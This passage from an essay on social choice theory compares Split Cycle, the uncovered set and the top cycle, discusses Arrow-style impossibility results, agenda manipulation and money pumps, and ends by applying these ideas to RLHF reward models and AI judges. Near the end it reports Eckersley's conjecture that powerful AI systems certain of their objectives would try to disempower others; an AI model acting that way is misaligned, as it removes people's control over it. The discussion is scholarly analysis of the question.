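They also satisfy expansion consistency. Under Split Cycle, removing options can't create new cycles, so if y defeats x on one menu, y also defeats x on any smaller menu that contains both. If the group chooses an option from each of two menus, then nothing defeats that option on the combined menu. The same argument works for covering. For the top cycle, an option chosen from both menus has a chain to every other option on each, and so to every other option on the combined menu.

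None of the three rules satisfies contraction consistency, because each follows the majority when choosing between two alternatives. With the nine voters, Split Cycle chooses a from the full menu but c when only a and c are available.

The uncovered set and Split Cycle can disagree completely. Holliday and Pacuit give an example with the same pattern as these margins.

| Majority win | Margin |
|---|---|
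| d over b | 11 |
| a over c | 9 |
| b over a | 7 |
| c over b | 5 |
| c over d | 3 |
| a over d | 1 |

Here c covers d, since c beats d and the only option that beats c also beats d. The uncovered set is a, b and c. But Split Cycle discards the last three wins, which leaves d as the only undefeated option.

The better answer depends on whether the size of a majority should matter. If a one-vote win should count as much as a landslide, choosing d over c is hard to justify. If larger wins should count for more, d has a good case because its two losses are the narrowest in the table. I find the case for considering margins more persuasive in a large electorate, where a tiny majority could easily have gone the other way, than in a committee that has agreed to be bound by simple majorities.

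### Weakening two of Arrow's conditions at once

All three rules violate independence. Under Split Cycle, a defeats b in the nine-voter profile. If voter 4 moves c from last place to first, a no longer defeats b, even though every voter still ranks a and b in the same order.

Holliday and Pacuit think this is the right result. With three equal blocs, equal treatment forces any rule without cycles to return a three-way tie. If such a rule also satisfied independence, the same 6 to 3 vote for a over b would produce a tie at every other profile, even those without a cycle. They argue that the votes on a pair determine the size of one option's advantage, but whether that advantage is large enough can depend on the rest of the election.

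The economist Nick Baigent proposed a weaker form of independence in 1987. It requires that if x beats y at one profile, y does not beat x at any other profile where each voter has the same preference between x and y as in the first. The three rules satisfy this condition because under each of them x can beat y only if a majority prefers x to y.

Baigent also proved that weakening independence is not enough by itself. Suppose a rule returns a complete and transitive ranking at every profile and satisfies weak Pareto and weak independence. If there are at least four options, somebody has a veto. (Baigent's original statement said three options, and Campbell and Kelly later pointed out that the theorem needs four.)

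Such a rule can have only one veto holder, so it can't spread the power by giving everyone a veto. Suppose Ann and Bob both had vetoes, Ann ranked x, y, z, Bob ranked z, x, y, and everyone else preferred x to y. By weak Pareto x beats y, so in a full ranking z must either lose to x or beat y. But Bob blocks x from beating z, and Ann blocks z from beating y. So no rule that meets Baigent's conditions can treat all voters alike.

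The Blau–Deb theorem shows that weakening only the ranking requirement isn't enough either, because acyclic rules that satisfy full independence still produce vetoes under fairly mild conditions. Split Cycle avoids both theorems by weakening independence and requiring only that defeats contain no cycles.

The other two rules also fit this pattern if we describe them as relations. For the top cycle, x ranks above y when a chain of majority wins or ties leads from x to y but none leads back. For the uncovered set, x ranks above y when x covers y, and all other pairs are ties.

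| Rule | Social relation | Weak Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Complete and transitive | No |
| Uncovered set | Complete and quasi-transitive | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Acyclic | Yes |

The top cycle gives a full ranking without a veto holder, so by Baigent's theorem it must violate weak Pareto once there are four options. It satisfies weak Pareto with three options, an odd number of voters and no individual ties. Suppose every voter prefers c to d. A violation would require a chain from d back to c, with one majority preferring d to a and another preferring a to c. Any two majorities share at least one voter, and that voter would prefer d to c, which contradicts the assumption.

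Gibbard showed that a quasi-transitive rule with full independence and weak Pareto has an oligarchy. Covering, in the middle row, is quasi-transitive but has no oligarchy. It is quasi-transitive because if x covers y and y covers z, then x beats z, and anything that beats x also beats y and therefore z.

### The advantage-standard model

Holliday and Kelley built a general model on the idea that the rest of the election can matter. In this model, a rule needs two numbers for each pair of candidates.

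- The advantage of x over y depends only on how people compare x and y. The advantage of y over x is the same number with the opposite sign.
- The standard for x to beat y depends only on the rest of the profile and is never negative.

Then x beats y exactly when the advantage is greater than the standard. Under majority rule, the advantage is the margin and the standard is always 0. Any rule that satisfies full independence also fits the model, because its standard can stay the same at every profile.

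All three rules use the margin as the advantage. Split Cycle sets the standard at the strength of the strongest chain from y back to x, or at 0 if there is no such chain. For the uncovered set, the standard is 0 if everything that beats x also beats y. Otherwise it is the number of voters, which no margin can exceed. For the top cycle, the standard is the number of voters if a chain of wins or ties leads from y back to x through other options, and 0 otherwise. The standards for the nine voters are as follows.

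| Win | Margin | Standard for the top cycle and the uncovered set | Standard for Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| b over c | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| c over a | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The model also shows why the top cycle kept d even though all three voters preferred c to d. The margin was 3, but a chain led from d back to c, so the standard was also 3.

A rule fits the model if and only if it satisfies weak independence and a condition that Holliday and Kelley call orderability. Roughly, orderability means that if replacing one set of opinions about x and y with another helps x in some context, the same replacement must not hurt x in another. Without this condition, we would have no consistent way to measure the advantage.

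The model can also explain how a rule responds to new voters. Suppose x is undefeated under Split Cycle and a new voter who ranks x first joins. Every rival's margin over x falls by 1. The standard that a rival must exceed falls by at most 1, since one voter changes each margin by at most 1, so x remains undefeated. By contrast, the standard for the uncovered set can drop from the number of voters to 0 in one step, and Holliday and Kelley report that under covering, an extra vote for x can make x lose.

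### Coherent IIA and what it singles out

Holliday and Pacuit propose a condition stronger than Baigent's, called Coherent IIA. If x defeats y in one election, then x must also defeat y in any other election that meets two requirements.

- The voters are the same, and each compares x and y as before.
- We can get the new margins from the old ones by deleting candidates other than x and y, and by reducing margins on other pairs, possibly to zero.

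These changes can weaken or remove majority cycles but can't create them, so they give no reason to withdraw a defeat.

Split Cycle satisfies Coherent IIA, but the other two rules don't. Suppose a beats both b and c, and b beats c. Enough voters then change their minds to make a and c tie. There is still no majority cycle, so Split Cycle keeps a's defeat of b and b's defeat of c. But b no longer covers c, because a beats b but not c. The top cycle now ranks a and b equally, because a chain leads from b through c to a.

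Holliday and Pacuit combine Coherent IIA with five other conditions, for elections in which voters don't rank candidates as tied.

- The rule treats voters alike and candidates alike.
- At least one candidate is always undefeated.
- If x defeats y, it still does when we replace each voter with two identical copies.
- In a two-candidate election, moving the winner up on a ballot doesn't undo the defeat.
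- Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings doesn't change any defeats.

Split Cycle satisfies all six conditions. Any defeat under another rule that satisfies them is also a defeat under Split Cycle, so Split Cycle is the most decisive of these rules.

To see why, suppose x defeats y under some other rule that meets the conditions, but not under Split Cycle. If we delete everyone except x and y, Coherent IIA implies that x still defeats y, and from equal treatment and the condition on two-candidate elections it follows that a majority must prefer x. Since Split Cycle discards this win, it has the smallest margin in some majority cycle. We now delete all candidates outside that cycle, reduce the other margins in the cycle to match x's margin over y, and reduce all remaining margins to zero. By Coherent IIA, x still defeats y. But the candidates in the cycle are now in symmetrical positions,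 so each must defeat the next and nobody is undefeated. (The conditions on copied and opposite ballots let us construct actual ballots with these margins.)

The six conditions alone don't single out one rule, since a rule under which nobody ever defeats anybody also satisfies them. The theorem depends most on Coherent IIA. Holliday and Pacuit find that, apart from Split Cycle and simple majority rule, it excludes every rule they survey, including the Borda count, instant runoff and covering. A supporter of the Borda count would probably reject Coherent IIA rather than accept Split Cycle.

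### Ties and spoilers

The main drawback of all three rules is that they often choose more than one option. Holliday and colleagues show that this happens partly because the rules resist spoilers, which are candidates who lose but change who wins.

In the 2000 presidential election in Florida, George W. Bush won more votes than Al Gore or Ralph Nader, but surveys suggest that Gore would have beaten Bush if Nader had not run. Bob Kiss won the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, by instant runoff, although the ranked ballots showed that majorities preferred Andy Montroll to each of the other candidates. Montroll would have won if the Republican, Kurt Wright, had not run.

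Binary expansion consistency rules this out. If the group chooses x from some set of candidates, and chooses only x in a two-way contest with y, it must still choose x when y is added to the set. This is a special case of expansion consistency, so all three rules satisfy it.

Since symmetrical profiles force ties, Holliday and colleagues require a single winner only when no pairwise contest is tied and no two margins are equal. With three candidates, Split Cycle meets this requirement because either one candidate beats both rivals, or there is a cycle and Split Cycle discards the defeat with the smallest margin, which leaves one winner. But they prove that with four candidates, no voting method that satisfies equal treatment and binary expansion consistency can meet it.

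An example shows the problem. Its margins are all odd, and Debord proved in 1987 that every collection of odd margins comes from some set of ballots.

| Majority win | Margin |
|---|---|
| d over b | 11 |
| d over c | 9 |
| b over c | 7 |
| a over b | 5 |
| c over a | 3 |
| a over d | 1 |

Suppose a rule chooses the candidate with the narrowest loss when three candidates form a cycle, as Split Cycle does. It chooses a from a, b and c. Since a beats d, binary expansion consistency requires the rule to choose a from all four candidates. The rule chooses d from a, c and d, and since d beats b, it must also choose d from all four. It therefore has two winners even though no two margins are equal. In this example, the top cycle accepts all four candidates, the uncovered set accepts a, c and d, and Split Cycle accepts a and d.

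A complete proof must also cover rules that resolve three-way cycles in other ways, including ways that depend on the exact ballots. Holliday and colleagues found a proof by hand only after adding two assumptions about copied and cancelled ballots. For the general result, they used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.

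The proof used margins because there were too many profiles to list. Six voters and five candidates already produce nearly three trillion. Patterns that differ only in the candidates' names counted as one, which left 2,086 cases with two to four candidates and different even margins from 2 to 12. A logical formula expressed the conditions in 38,092 clauses, with a variable for each possible winner in each case. A solver found that the formula can't be satisfied, so no rule based on margins meets the conditions. A separate argument on paper showed that if any voting method met them, a method based on margins would too.

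The weak point of such a proof is the translation into logic, where a mistake could make the formula impossible to satisfy even if some rule meets the conditions. The team therefore used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that any rule meeting the conditions would satisfy the formula. They also reduced the 2,086 cases to 716 that still produce the impossibility. This leaves less to check, though 716 cases are still too many to read through.

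Their other theorem uses a different decisiveness condition, which says that adding a candidate who loses a two-way contest to a current winner must not increase the number of winners. With six or more candidates, no rule can satisfy both this condition and binary expansion consistency if it also treats all voters equally, treats all candidates equally, and picks one winner from each pair that isn't exactly tied. With up to five candidates, some rule meets all these conditions.

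A tiebreaker can't remove the conflict. In the four-candidate example, two well-known methods each pick one of Split Cycle's winners. Ranked Pairs goes through the wins from largest margin to smallest, skips any that would complete a cycle with those it has already kept, and elects a. Then d can complain about b, because d beats b and would have won if b had not run. Minimax elects d, whose worst loss is the narrowest. Then a can complain about d, because a beats d and would have won if d had not run.

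A group can avoid the problem by giving up equal treatment. It can fix the order of the options in advance and choose the first one that no later option beats. This rule always produces one winner and satisfies binary expansion consistency. But with the order a, b, c, the nine voters would choose b, although a beats b by 6 to 3, and a different order could produce a different winner.

Holliday and Pacuit prefer to keep the tiebreaker separate from the rule because they think losing a tiebreak, by lot or otherwise, is not the same as being defeated by the voters. This seems reasonable if ties are uncommon. In a large electorate where every ranking of four candidates is equally likely, some candidate beats all the others about 82 percent of the time, so Split Cycle can produce a tie in at most about 18 percent of elections. In a committee of five or seven people, equal margins are much more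 common, and the choice of tiebreaker matters more.

### Candidates who resemble each other

Spoilers are often similar to the candidates they hurt. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The two Republicans together won nearly 60 percent of the vote, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, came first with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923.

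Voting theorists call a group of candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, in any order. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing one of them changes neither whether the group wins nor whether anyone outside it wins. Split Cycle has this property. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) examines a stronger requirement, composition consistency, which also covers which members of the group win. The rule must give the same result as choosing first among groups of clones and then within each winning group.

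They find that most well-known clone-independent rules fail this test, but one version of the uncovered set passes it. The nine-voter example shows how Split Cycle can fail. Suppose we replace a with two clones, a₁ and a₂, and five of the nine voters prefer a₂ to a₁. Then a₂ beats a₁ by 1, a₁ beats b by 3, b beats c by 5, and c beats a₂ by 1. Split Cycle discards the two wins with margin 1, which leaves both clones undefeated, although a direct vote between them would choose a₂. The uncovered set excludes a₁ because a₂ beats it and the only option that beats a₂ also beats a₁. The top cycle includes all four options.

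Berker and colleagues give an efficient way to fix this weakness in any rule that treats options alike. Their method groups clones and applies the rule at each level, which makes the rule composition-consistent. The modified rule still chooses any candidate who beats all the others. In the example with two clones, Split Cycle would first choose the group containing a₁ and a₂, and then a₂ alone.

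## Whether a group must choose consistently across menus

Split Cycle chooses a for the nine voters, but c if b withdraws. A person who chose this way might seem confused, like the diner in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* who picks apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that there is also crème caramel. It is less clear that a group must avoid such reversals, especially since contraction consistency is incompatible with following the majority on every pair.

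### Buchanan's objection and Arrow's reply

James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had treated society as if it were a person. We can judge a person's choices by how well they serve that person's aims, but Buchanan thought society has no aims apart from its members', so there is nothing for a social ranking to describe. He wrote that voting and the market rest on an individualism that "presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day*). He and Gordon Tullock repeated the point in 1962 in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, where they found group rationality hard to understand unless the group is a kind of organism. Buchanan even saw an advantage in cycles, because they stop any one majority from getting its way permanently.

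The political scientist William Riker also doubted that there was a social will, but drew a gloomier conclusion. According to *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (Patty and Penn 2015), he thought talk of a popular will was meaningless and that perhaps the only benefit of democracy was the chance to throw bad politicians out.

Buchanan's objection defeats the argument that groups need rankings because rational people have them. But the members may have their own reasons to want consistent decisions. Arrow gave one in the second edition of his book (1963), where he argued that transitivity makes the group's final choice independent of the path taken to it. This reason doesn't require society to have a mind, since the members themselves lose out if an accident of procedure decides the result.

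### Whoever orders the votes

Suppose the nine voters use majority rule to choose between two options, then between the winner and the third. Since a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the option that enters last always wins.

| First vote | Second vote | Winner if voters are sincere | Winner if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | winner against c | c | b |
| a against c | winner against b | b | a |
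| b against c | winner against a | a | c |

Law & Liberty's *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?* describes the same problem with three legislators. The problem worried Riker and Barry Weingast because it lets whoever sets the order of votes choose the law.

Looking ahead doesn't help the voters much. In the first row, they can see that c will beat a but lose to b in the second vote, so the first vote is in effect a choice between c and b. Seven of the nine prefer b. Voters 1 to 4 vote against a, their favourite, to avoid c. But each option still wins under exactly one of the three orders, so a chair who knows how the voters will behave can get any result.

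A full ranking would prevent this, apart from ties, but Arrow's argument doesn't require one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow didn't develop the idea of path independence further. Plott (1973) did, and found that a quasi-transitive relation is enough for path independence if the group keeps all the acceptable options at each stage.

Real agendas usually keep only one option at a time, so suppose the current option stays unless another beats it. If an option needs six votes to beat another and the order is c, a, b, then a fails to replace c, and b replaces c by 7 to 2. The group chooses b, although a would have beaten b by 6 to 3. If an option needs seven votes, the relation is quasi-transitive. The order still matters, since the group chooses a if it comes first and b otherwise, but it never chooses c.

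Under a quasi-transitive relation, this kind of agenda never ends with an option that another one beats. The winner beats every option that held its place earlier, so anything that beats the winner would also have beaten those options and replaced whichever one it faced. The chair can therefore choose only among unbeaten options. With Arrow's other conditions, however, quasi-transitivity also produces an oligarchy, which is a serious drawback for a way of limiting the chair's power.

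A group can often limit the chair's influence more easily by not voting in stages. If it collects rankings once and applies Split Cycle or the top cycle to the whole menu, the chair has no order of votes to manipulate. Someone can still influence the result by adding or removing options, so the group also needs a fair way to decide what goes on the menu. Arrow's reply is strongest for bodies that can't avoid voting in stages, such as a legislature that considers one amendment after another.

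### Taking money from a committee

The earlier trader who swapped b away and then paid to get it back is an example of a money pump. This argument for consistency is usually about one person, but we can tell the same story about a group. Suppose the nine voters jointly own a building that they can use for a, b or c. They now use it for a, and a contractor charges each of them $100 for every change. The fee is too small to change anyone's vote.

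The nine owners vote 5 to 4 to pay for a change from a to c, then 7 to 2 to change from c to b, and then 6 to 3 to change from b back to a. The building is as it was, and each owner is $300 poorer. All nine would rather have refused every offer, so this is a real loss even if, as Buchanan thought, there is no such thing as social utility.

The argument doesn't apply to a group that votes once. If the owners choose a use for the building and can't reopen the question, there is no second trade. They may choose an option that a majority would have liked to replace, but nobody can charge them for trading their way round the cycle.

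Even owners who vote repeatedly can protect themselves by looking ahead. Suppose they know the contractor will make these three offers in order, but will leave as soon as they refuse one. If they accepted the second offer, they would accept the third too, and end up with a after paying three fees. Five of them would rather have c and pay one fee, so they refuse the second offer. The same five accept the first offer, because they prefer c to a by enough to pay the fee.

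A group with a quasi-transitive relation can lose money to a money pump if it is willing to swap tied options. Blocking every such pump requires a full ranking, and requiring one at every profile could lead to a dictator. If the group instead keeps what it has in a tie, acyclicity is enough to stop it from going in circles.

Most costly reversals in politics come from changes in preferences or in who governs, rather than from inconsistent choice across menus. Britain nationalized its steel industry in 1951, began selling it back to private owners in 1953, nationalized most of it again in 1967 and sold it in 1988. Governments with different majorities made these decisions. Even a rule that produces a complete, transitive ranking at every profile can reverse its choice when the profile changes.

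### Malice and intensity

Gibbard attributes Arrow's impossibility mainly to independence combined with a requirement he calls fixity. Under fixity, a single social preference relation determines the group's choices from every menu, so the result for a pair of options also applies in every larger menu that contains them.

Gibbard objects that Arrow's argument for independence, that views about unavailable options shouldn't matter, leaves no reason to accept fixity. People's views about a third option can reveal malice or how strongly they feel about the other two. If we may use this evidence only when the third option is on the menu, we should expect the choice between the other two to depend on the menu.

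Suppose a family has to decide whether Carol keeps an inherited painting or gives it to a museum. Carol wants to keep it, but her brother Dan prefers the museum. The other relatives are undecided at first, then side with Dan because his reason seems public-spirited. Now suppose the will also lets the family destroy the painting. Dan says he would rather destroy it than let Carol have it, which makes his support for the museum look like spite. The relatives could then reasonably let Carol keep the painting, even though nobody prefers destroying it to giving it to the museum.

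To illustrate intensity of preference, suppose nine colleagues are choosing a restaurant, and five prefer the Indian to the Italian. If these are the only two options, the Indian wins. With a burger bar and a noodle bar also on the menu, the colleagues rank the four restaurants as follows.

| Colleagues | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Five | Indian, Italian, burgers, noodles |
| Four | Italian, burgers, noodles, Indian |

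The four now seem to dislike the Indian restaurant quite strongly, while the five put the Italian second. The Italian beats the Indian by 22 points to 15 under the Borda count, which gives three points for first place and none for last.

Both families and colleagues could ask about the extra options even when those options aren't available. But this would violate independence, which supports Gibbard's point that we can't ignore what a group would learn by asking when the menu is small and also require the same choice when the menu is larger.

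The evidence may be weak, though. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are, and someone who wants the Italian could suggest two slightly worse places to raise its Borda score. Dan could also hide his spite once he knew it would count against him. Gibbard gives a reason to allow some reversals, but a designer still has to ask whether the rule reverses its choice for that kind of reason.

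### When the menu carries information or a norm applies

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) objected more generally that whether choices from different menus are consistent depends on something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

A menu can carry information. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a customer who orders chicken at a restaurant that offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak if there are also frog's legs. The customer doesn't want frog's legs, but takes them as a sign that the cook can be trusted with a steak.

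The menu can also determine what a norm allows. A modest person may refuse to take the largest slice of cake. If there are two slices, this person takes the smaller, but if there is also a third, even larger slice, they can take the one they left before.

The restaurant example is a weaker objection to contraction consistency for groups than for individuals. If voters learn something from a menu and change their rankings, the profile has changed, so a different choice by the group need not violate the condition.

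A norm that binds the group itself is a better counterexample. Suppose a city council sets its members' pay, and the law forbids it to choose the largest increase on the menu. All the members want as large an increase as possible. If the options are 2 and 4 percent, they must choose 2. If 6 percent is also an option, they choose 4. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so the reversal is due entirely to the law.

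We could restore consistency by counting "4 percent when 6 is available" and "4 percent when it is the maximum" as different options. But if we can always redescribe options by their menus, choices from different menus can never be inconsistent. To decide which differences matter, we have to know what the council is trying to do, as Sen said.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, answered Sen by including the norm in the test. In the council's case, we first remove the option that the law forbids, then check whether a ranking explains the choice among the rest. The ranking 6, 4, 2 explains both choices. This works only if we know the norm independently of the choices, because otherwise we could invent one that forbids whatever the council didn't choose.

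Giving up consistency across menus doesn't avoid Arrow's problem. Sen (1993) extended Arrow's theorem without requiring any internal consistency of social choice. An impossibility might arise even on a single menu. For example, if any six of nine voters can exclude an option whenever they all prefer another available option to it, three equal blocs with cyclic preferences over three options will exclude all three.

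### Edwin, Angelina and the judge

Gibbard also used marriage to show that quasi-transitivity can conflict with weak Pareto and a right to refuse. In his best-known version, published in 1974, Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who wants whatever she wants. Edwin would rather stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge.

| Person | Ranking, best first |
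|---|---|
| Angelina | Marry Edwin, marry the judge, stay single |
| The judge | Same as Angelina |
| Edwin | Angelina stays single, she marries him, she marries the judge |

Edwin can refuse to marry Angelina, so society ranks her staying single above her marrying him. All three people prefer her marrying Edwin to her marrying the judge, so by weak Pareto society ranks those two outcomes the same way. Quasi-transitivity then ranks her staying single above her marrying the judge. But she and the judge both prefer marrying each other to her staying single, and if they have a right to marry, society must rank these outcomes in the opposite order.

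The argument uses only one profile, so it doesn't need independence. Sen had made a similar remark about his own liberal paradox. *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* quotes him as saying that he required only that a best option exist in each choice situation, not transitivity or independence.

John Weymark corrected Gibbard's account of the marriage argument by pointing out that it relies on a group right. Edwin can refuse by himself, but Angelina and the judge can marry only if both agree. Someone who recognizes only individual rights can therefore reject one step of the argument, but must still deal with the cycle in Ann and Bob's decorating plans, which involves only individual rights.

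Gibbard's solution was to let people waive their rights. If Edwin refuses Angelina, she marries the judge, which Edwin likes even less than marrying her himself. This gives him a reason to waive his right and marry her. If the judge were unavailable, Edwin would refuse and they would both stay single. Adding the judge therefore changes the outcome from both staying single to Angelina marrying Edwin, even though she doesn't marry the judge. This violates contraction consistency, but Edwin's reason for changing his decision is easy to understand.

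### Explaining a choice without a ranking

Even if a group doesn't have to choose consistently, its members may want some protection against arbitrary decisions. One possibility is to require the group to have reasons for its choices. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, describe Liza, who puts down a book to work on an essay. She might enjoy writing, have a deadline, or not want to let down her co-author, and reasons like these can in principle make sense of her choice. A majority may have no shared reason, because its members can vote the same way for different reasons.

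In *Legitimacy and Choice* (2014), Patty and Penn base legitimacy on explanation. They argue that when people's preferences or other criteria don't determine a best option, a legitimate choice needs an explanation beyond how the group combined those criteria. The explanation relies on a principle, which they describe in *Principles and Legitimate Choice* (2014) as the accepted way of comparing options, such as majority preference or maximizing wealth. The principle may contain cycles.

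In *The Possible Dream*, a review of their book, Nou says that every step of the explanation must fit the principle, that later steps must follow from earlier ones, and that the explanation must account for the options the group left out. One way to make this precise is to require a list of options that ends with the group's choice. Each option on the list must beat all those before it, and each option not on the list must lose to at least one that is.

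If one option beats every other by majority, it is the only choice the group can explain, because no list can leave it out or put another option after it. In the earlier majority cycle, where three voters all preferred c to d, the group can explain a, b or c but not d. This test therefore rules out one bad choice that the top cycle includes.

But it does not rule out any option in the nine-voter cycle. The list b, a explains the choice of a, since a beats b, and b beats c, which is not on the list. Similarly, the list c, b explains the choice of b, and the list a, c explains the choice of c. So a chair who has used the agenda to get any of the three can also explain the choice.

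The choice of principle leaves even more room. Patty and Penn deliberately set aside how a group arrives at its principle, and acknowledge in *Theory and Method* (2014) that their theory doesn't say what the principle should be. The nine voters can justify a by counting first places, or b by choosing the option with the fewest last places, since only two voters rank b last. Anyone who can pick the principle after seeing the ballots has almost as much freedom as the chair.

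American courts limit this freedom in some cases. Nou mentions the Chenery principle, under which a government agency must defend its action in court using the reasons it gave when it acted. She thinks Patty and Penn should also have discussed hard look review, which requires agencies to connect their decisions to the facts and explain why they rejected particular alternatives. These rules stop an agency from inventing a justification afterwards, but it can still choose a convenient principle when it makes the decision.

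A stricter requirement would be that the group adopt the principle before anyone knows the votes or the menu, and keep using it in later decisions. The group would then have to be consistent in its reasons, though not always in the options it chooses. If the nine voters adopt Split Cycle in advance, they can explain why they choose a from all three options but c when b is missing. Without b there is no cycle, so c's narrow win over a counts.

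## Whether an AI system needs a social ranking

Companies that train AI chatbots also have to combine the preferences of many people, usually without holding a vote. The language model behind a chatbot can answer the same question in many ways, and people disagree about which answers are best. The standard way to train on their opinions produces a complete and transitive ranking of the answers, even if nobody needs one.

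### How a reward model ranks responses

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that putting all responses on one scale forces the group's preferences into a transitive ranking.

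Suppose the nine voters rank three responses, a, b and c, as before. Scores that matched all three majorities would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. More generally, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair ties, some set of scores matches every majority if and only if there is no majority cycle. They don't assume any particular formula linking scores to votes, so a better formula wouldn't help.

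Scores can match every win in an acyclic relation, but they can also rank alternatives that the relation leaves tied. With nine voters and a threshold of six votes, a beats b, b beats c, and a ties with c. Any scores that match the two wins put a above c, although five of the voters prefer c to a.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that the share of people who prefer x to y is

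1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Halpern and colleagues show that when people's preferences don't fit this formula, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda scores, given unlimited data and a separate score for every response. In our example, a and b have 10 points each and c has 7, so if every pair is compared equally often, a and b get the same fitted score, about 0.45 above c's.

| Comparison | Voters who agree | Share the fitted model predicts |
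|---|---|---|
| a over b | 67% | 50% |
| b over c | 78% | 61% |
| a over c | 44% | 61% |

The model treats a clear majority for a over b as an even split, and it reverses the majority between a and c.

Further training can magnify a small difference in scores. In its simplest version, this training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β controls how far the language model may move from its original behaviour. If a, b and c start out equally likely, c's probability falls to 24 percent when β is 1 and to about 0.5 percent when β is 10.

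Like Borda scores, these scores also depend on which other responses are compared. If paraphrases of c make up half the sample and a and b make up a quarter each, b gets the highest score. If paraphrases of b make up half instead, a gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to define how similar two responses must be to count as near-duplicates.

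Real reward models can't choose a separate score for each response, because they have to generalize to responses nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about models that compute scores as a weighted sum of fixed features. For some sets of preferences, such a model, fitted by the usual methods, ranks one response above another that everyone prefers to it. A reward model can thus violate weak Pareto as well as independence, but it always returns a ranking.

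### How far current training depends on scores

*Open Rubric System* (February 2026) describes single-score reward models as still standard in RLHF. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) likewise says the Bradley–Terry approach dominates current practice in reward modelling.

But RLHF is no longer the only important kind of reinforcement learning. When a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with a signal for whether the answer is correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method. This signal ranks answers on two levels, correct and incorrect, but Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the signal doesn't combine people's opinions.

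*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a shift from simple reward models towards AI judges for essays, advice and other open-ended work. Some of these judges write out their reasoning, and many compare two responses at a time. The training algorithm still needs a number for each response, so developers convert the comparisons into scores.

One common conversion uses the share of comparisons a response wins against other responses to the same prompt. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (November 2026) does this separately for each criterion and then takes a weighted average. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) tests a simpler version, among other methods. Both use a form of the Borda count. If our nine voters were the judges, a and b would each win 56 percent of their comparisons and c would win 39 percent.

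*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes another conversion for tasks without a checkable answer. An AI judge compares each response with one fixed reference. If the nine voters did the judging, the winner would depend on the reference, because c would do best against a, a against b, and b against c.

Pairwise comparisons can still improve training. *MatrixReward* (2026) reports an average of 63.0 across four benchmarks for a method based on comparisons, against 56.1 for the best method that scored each response separately. When the same method started from separate scores instead, its average fell to 57.9. The comparisons evidently contain useful information, even though the method reduces them to rewards.

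In much of this work, a single AI judge applies several criteria, and nobody polls a population. Cycles can still arise, because the rankings of three responses by accuracy, brevity and kindness can differ as much as the rankings of three voters.

### What researchers want instead

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking of options. The argument came mainly from population ethics, where several appealing principles can together produce a cyclic ranking. Eckersley proposed leaving some options unranked, or assigning probabilities to different rankings.

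Eckersley proved a limit for each proposal. If we resolve a cycle by leaving comparisons unranked and keep the relation transitive, we must leave at least two comparisons unranked. If we use probabilities, we must violate at least one step of an n-step cycle with probability at least 1/n. For a, b and c, we reach this limit by giving the rankings abc, bca and cab equal chances, so that each majority loses a third of the time.

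The paper also makes two conjectures that do not follow from its theorems. The first is that powerful systems that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that systems that are uncertain about their objectives generally won't do so unless others threaten a wide range of objectives.

An incomplete ranking also doesn't determine what to do when the best options aren't ranked against each other. Eckersley's suggestions include waiting, choosing at random and asking a human supervisor, though the last of these could give the supervisor a great deal of power. If the ranking comes from people's votes, Weymark's theorem about oligarchies applies.

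In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no unique voting rule can align AI democratically. But Mishra assumes that the rule must produce a transitive ranking and satisfy independence. A system that only chooses responses doesn't need the ranking, and Bradley–Terry reward models already violate independence.

Mishra's other argument uses Sen's liberal paradox, which is harder to avoid because it requires only a choice, not a full ranking. The paper's example, about two people and three statements on a political party, doesn't produce the conflict, because one statement respects both people's rights and neither of the others is better for both people. The conflict does arise with Ann and Bob's decorating plans. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build systems for narrower groups of users. Publishing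 the rule would be useful even for a developer who rejects both arguments, because outsiders could then see how the rule treats disagreement.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe both kinds of output in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. In one proposal, a panel ranks several responses, a voting rule combines the rankings, and developers train a reward model on the result. In the other, a model predicts how different people would rate each response, and a rule picks a winner. Developers could train the chatbot to imitate these winners, or hold a simulated vote for each user query.

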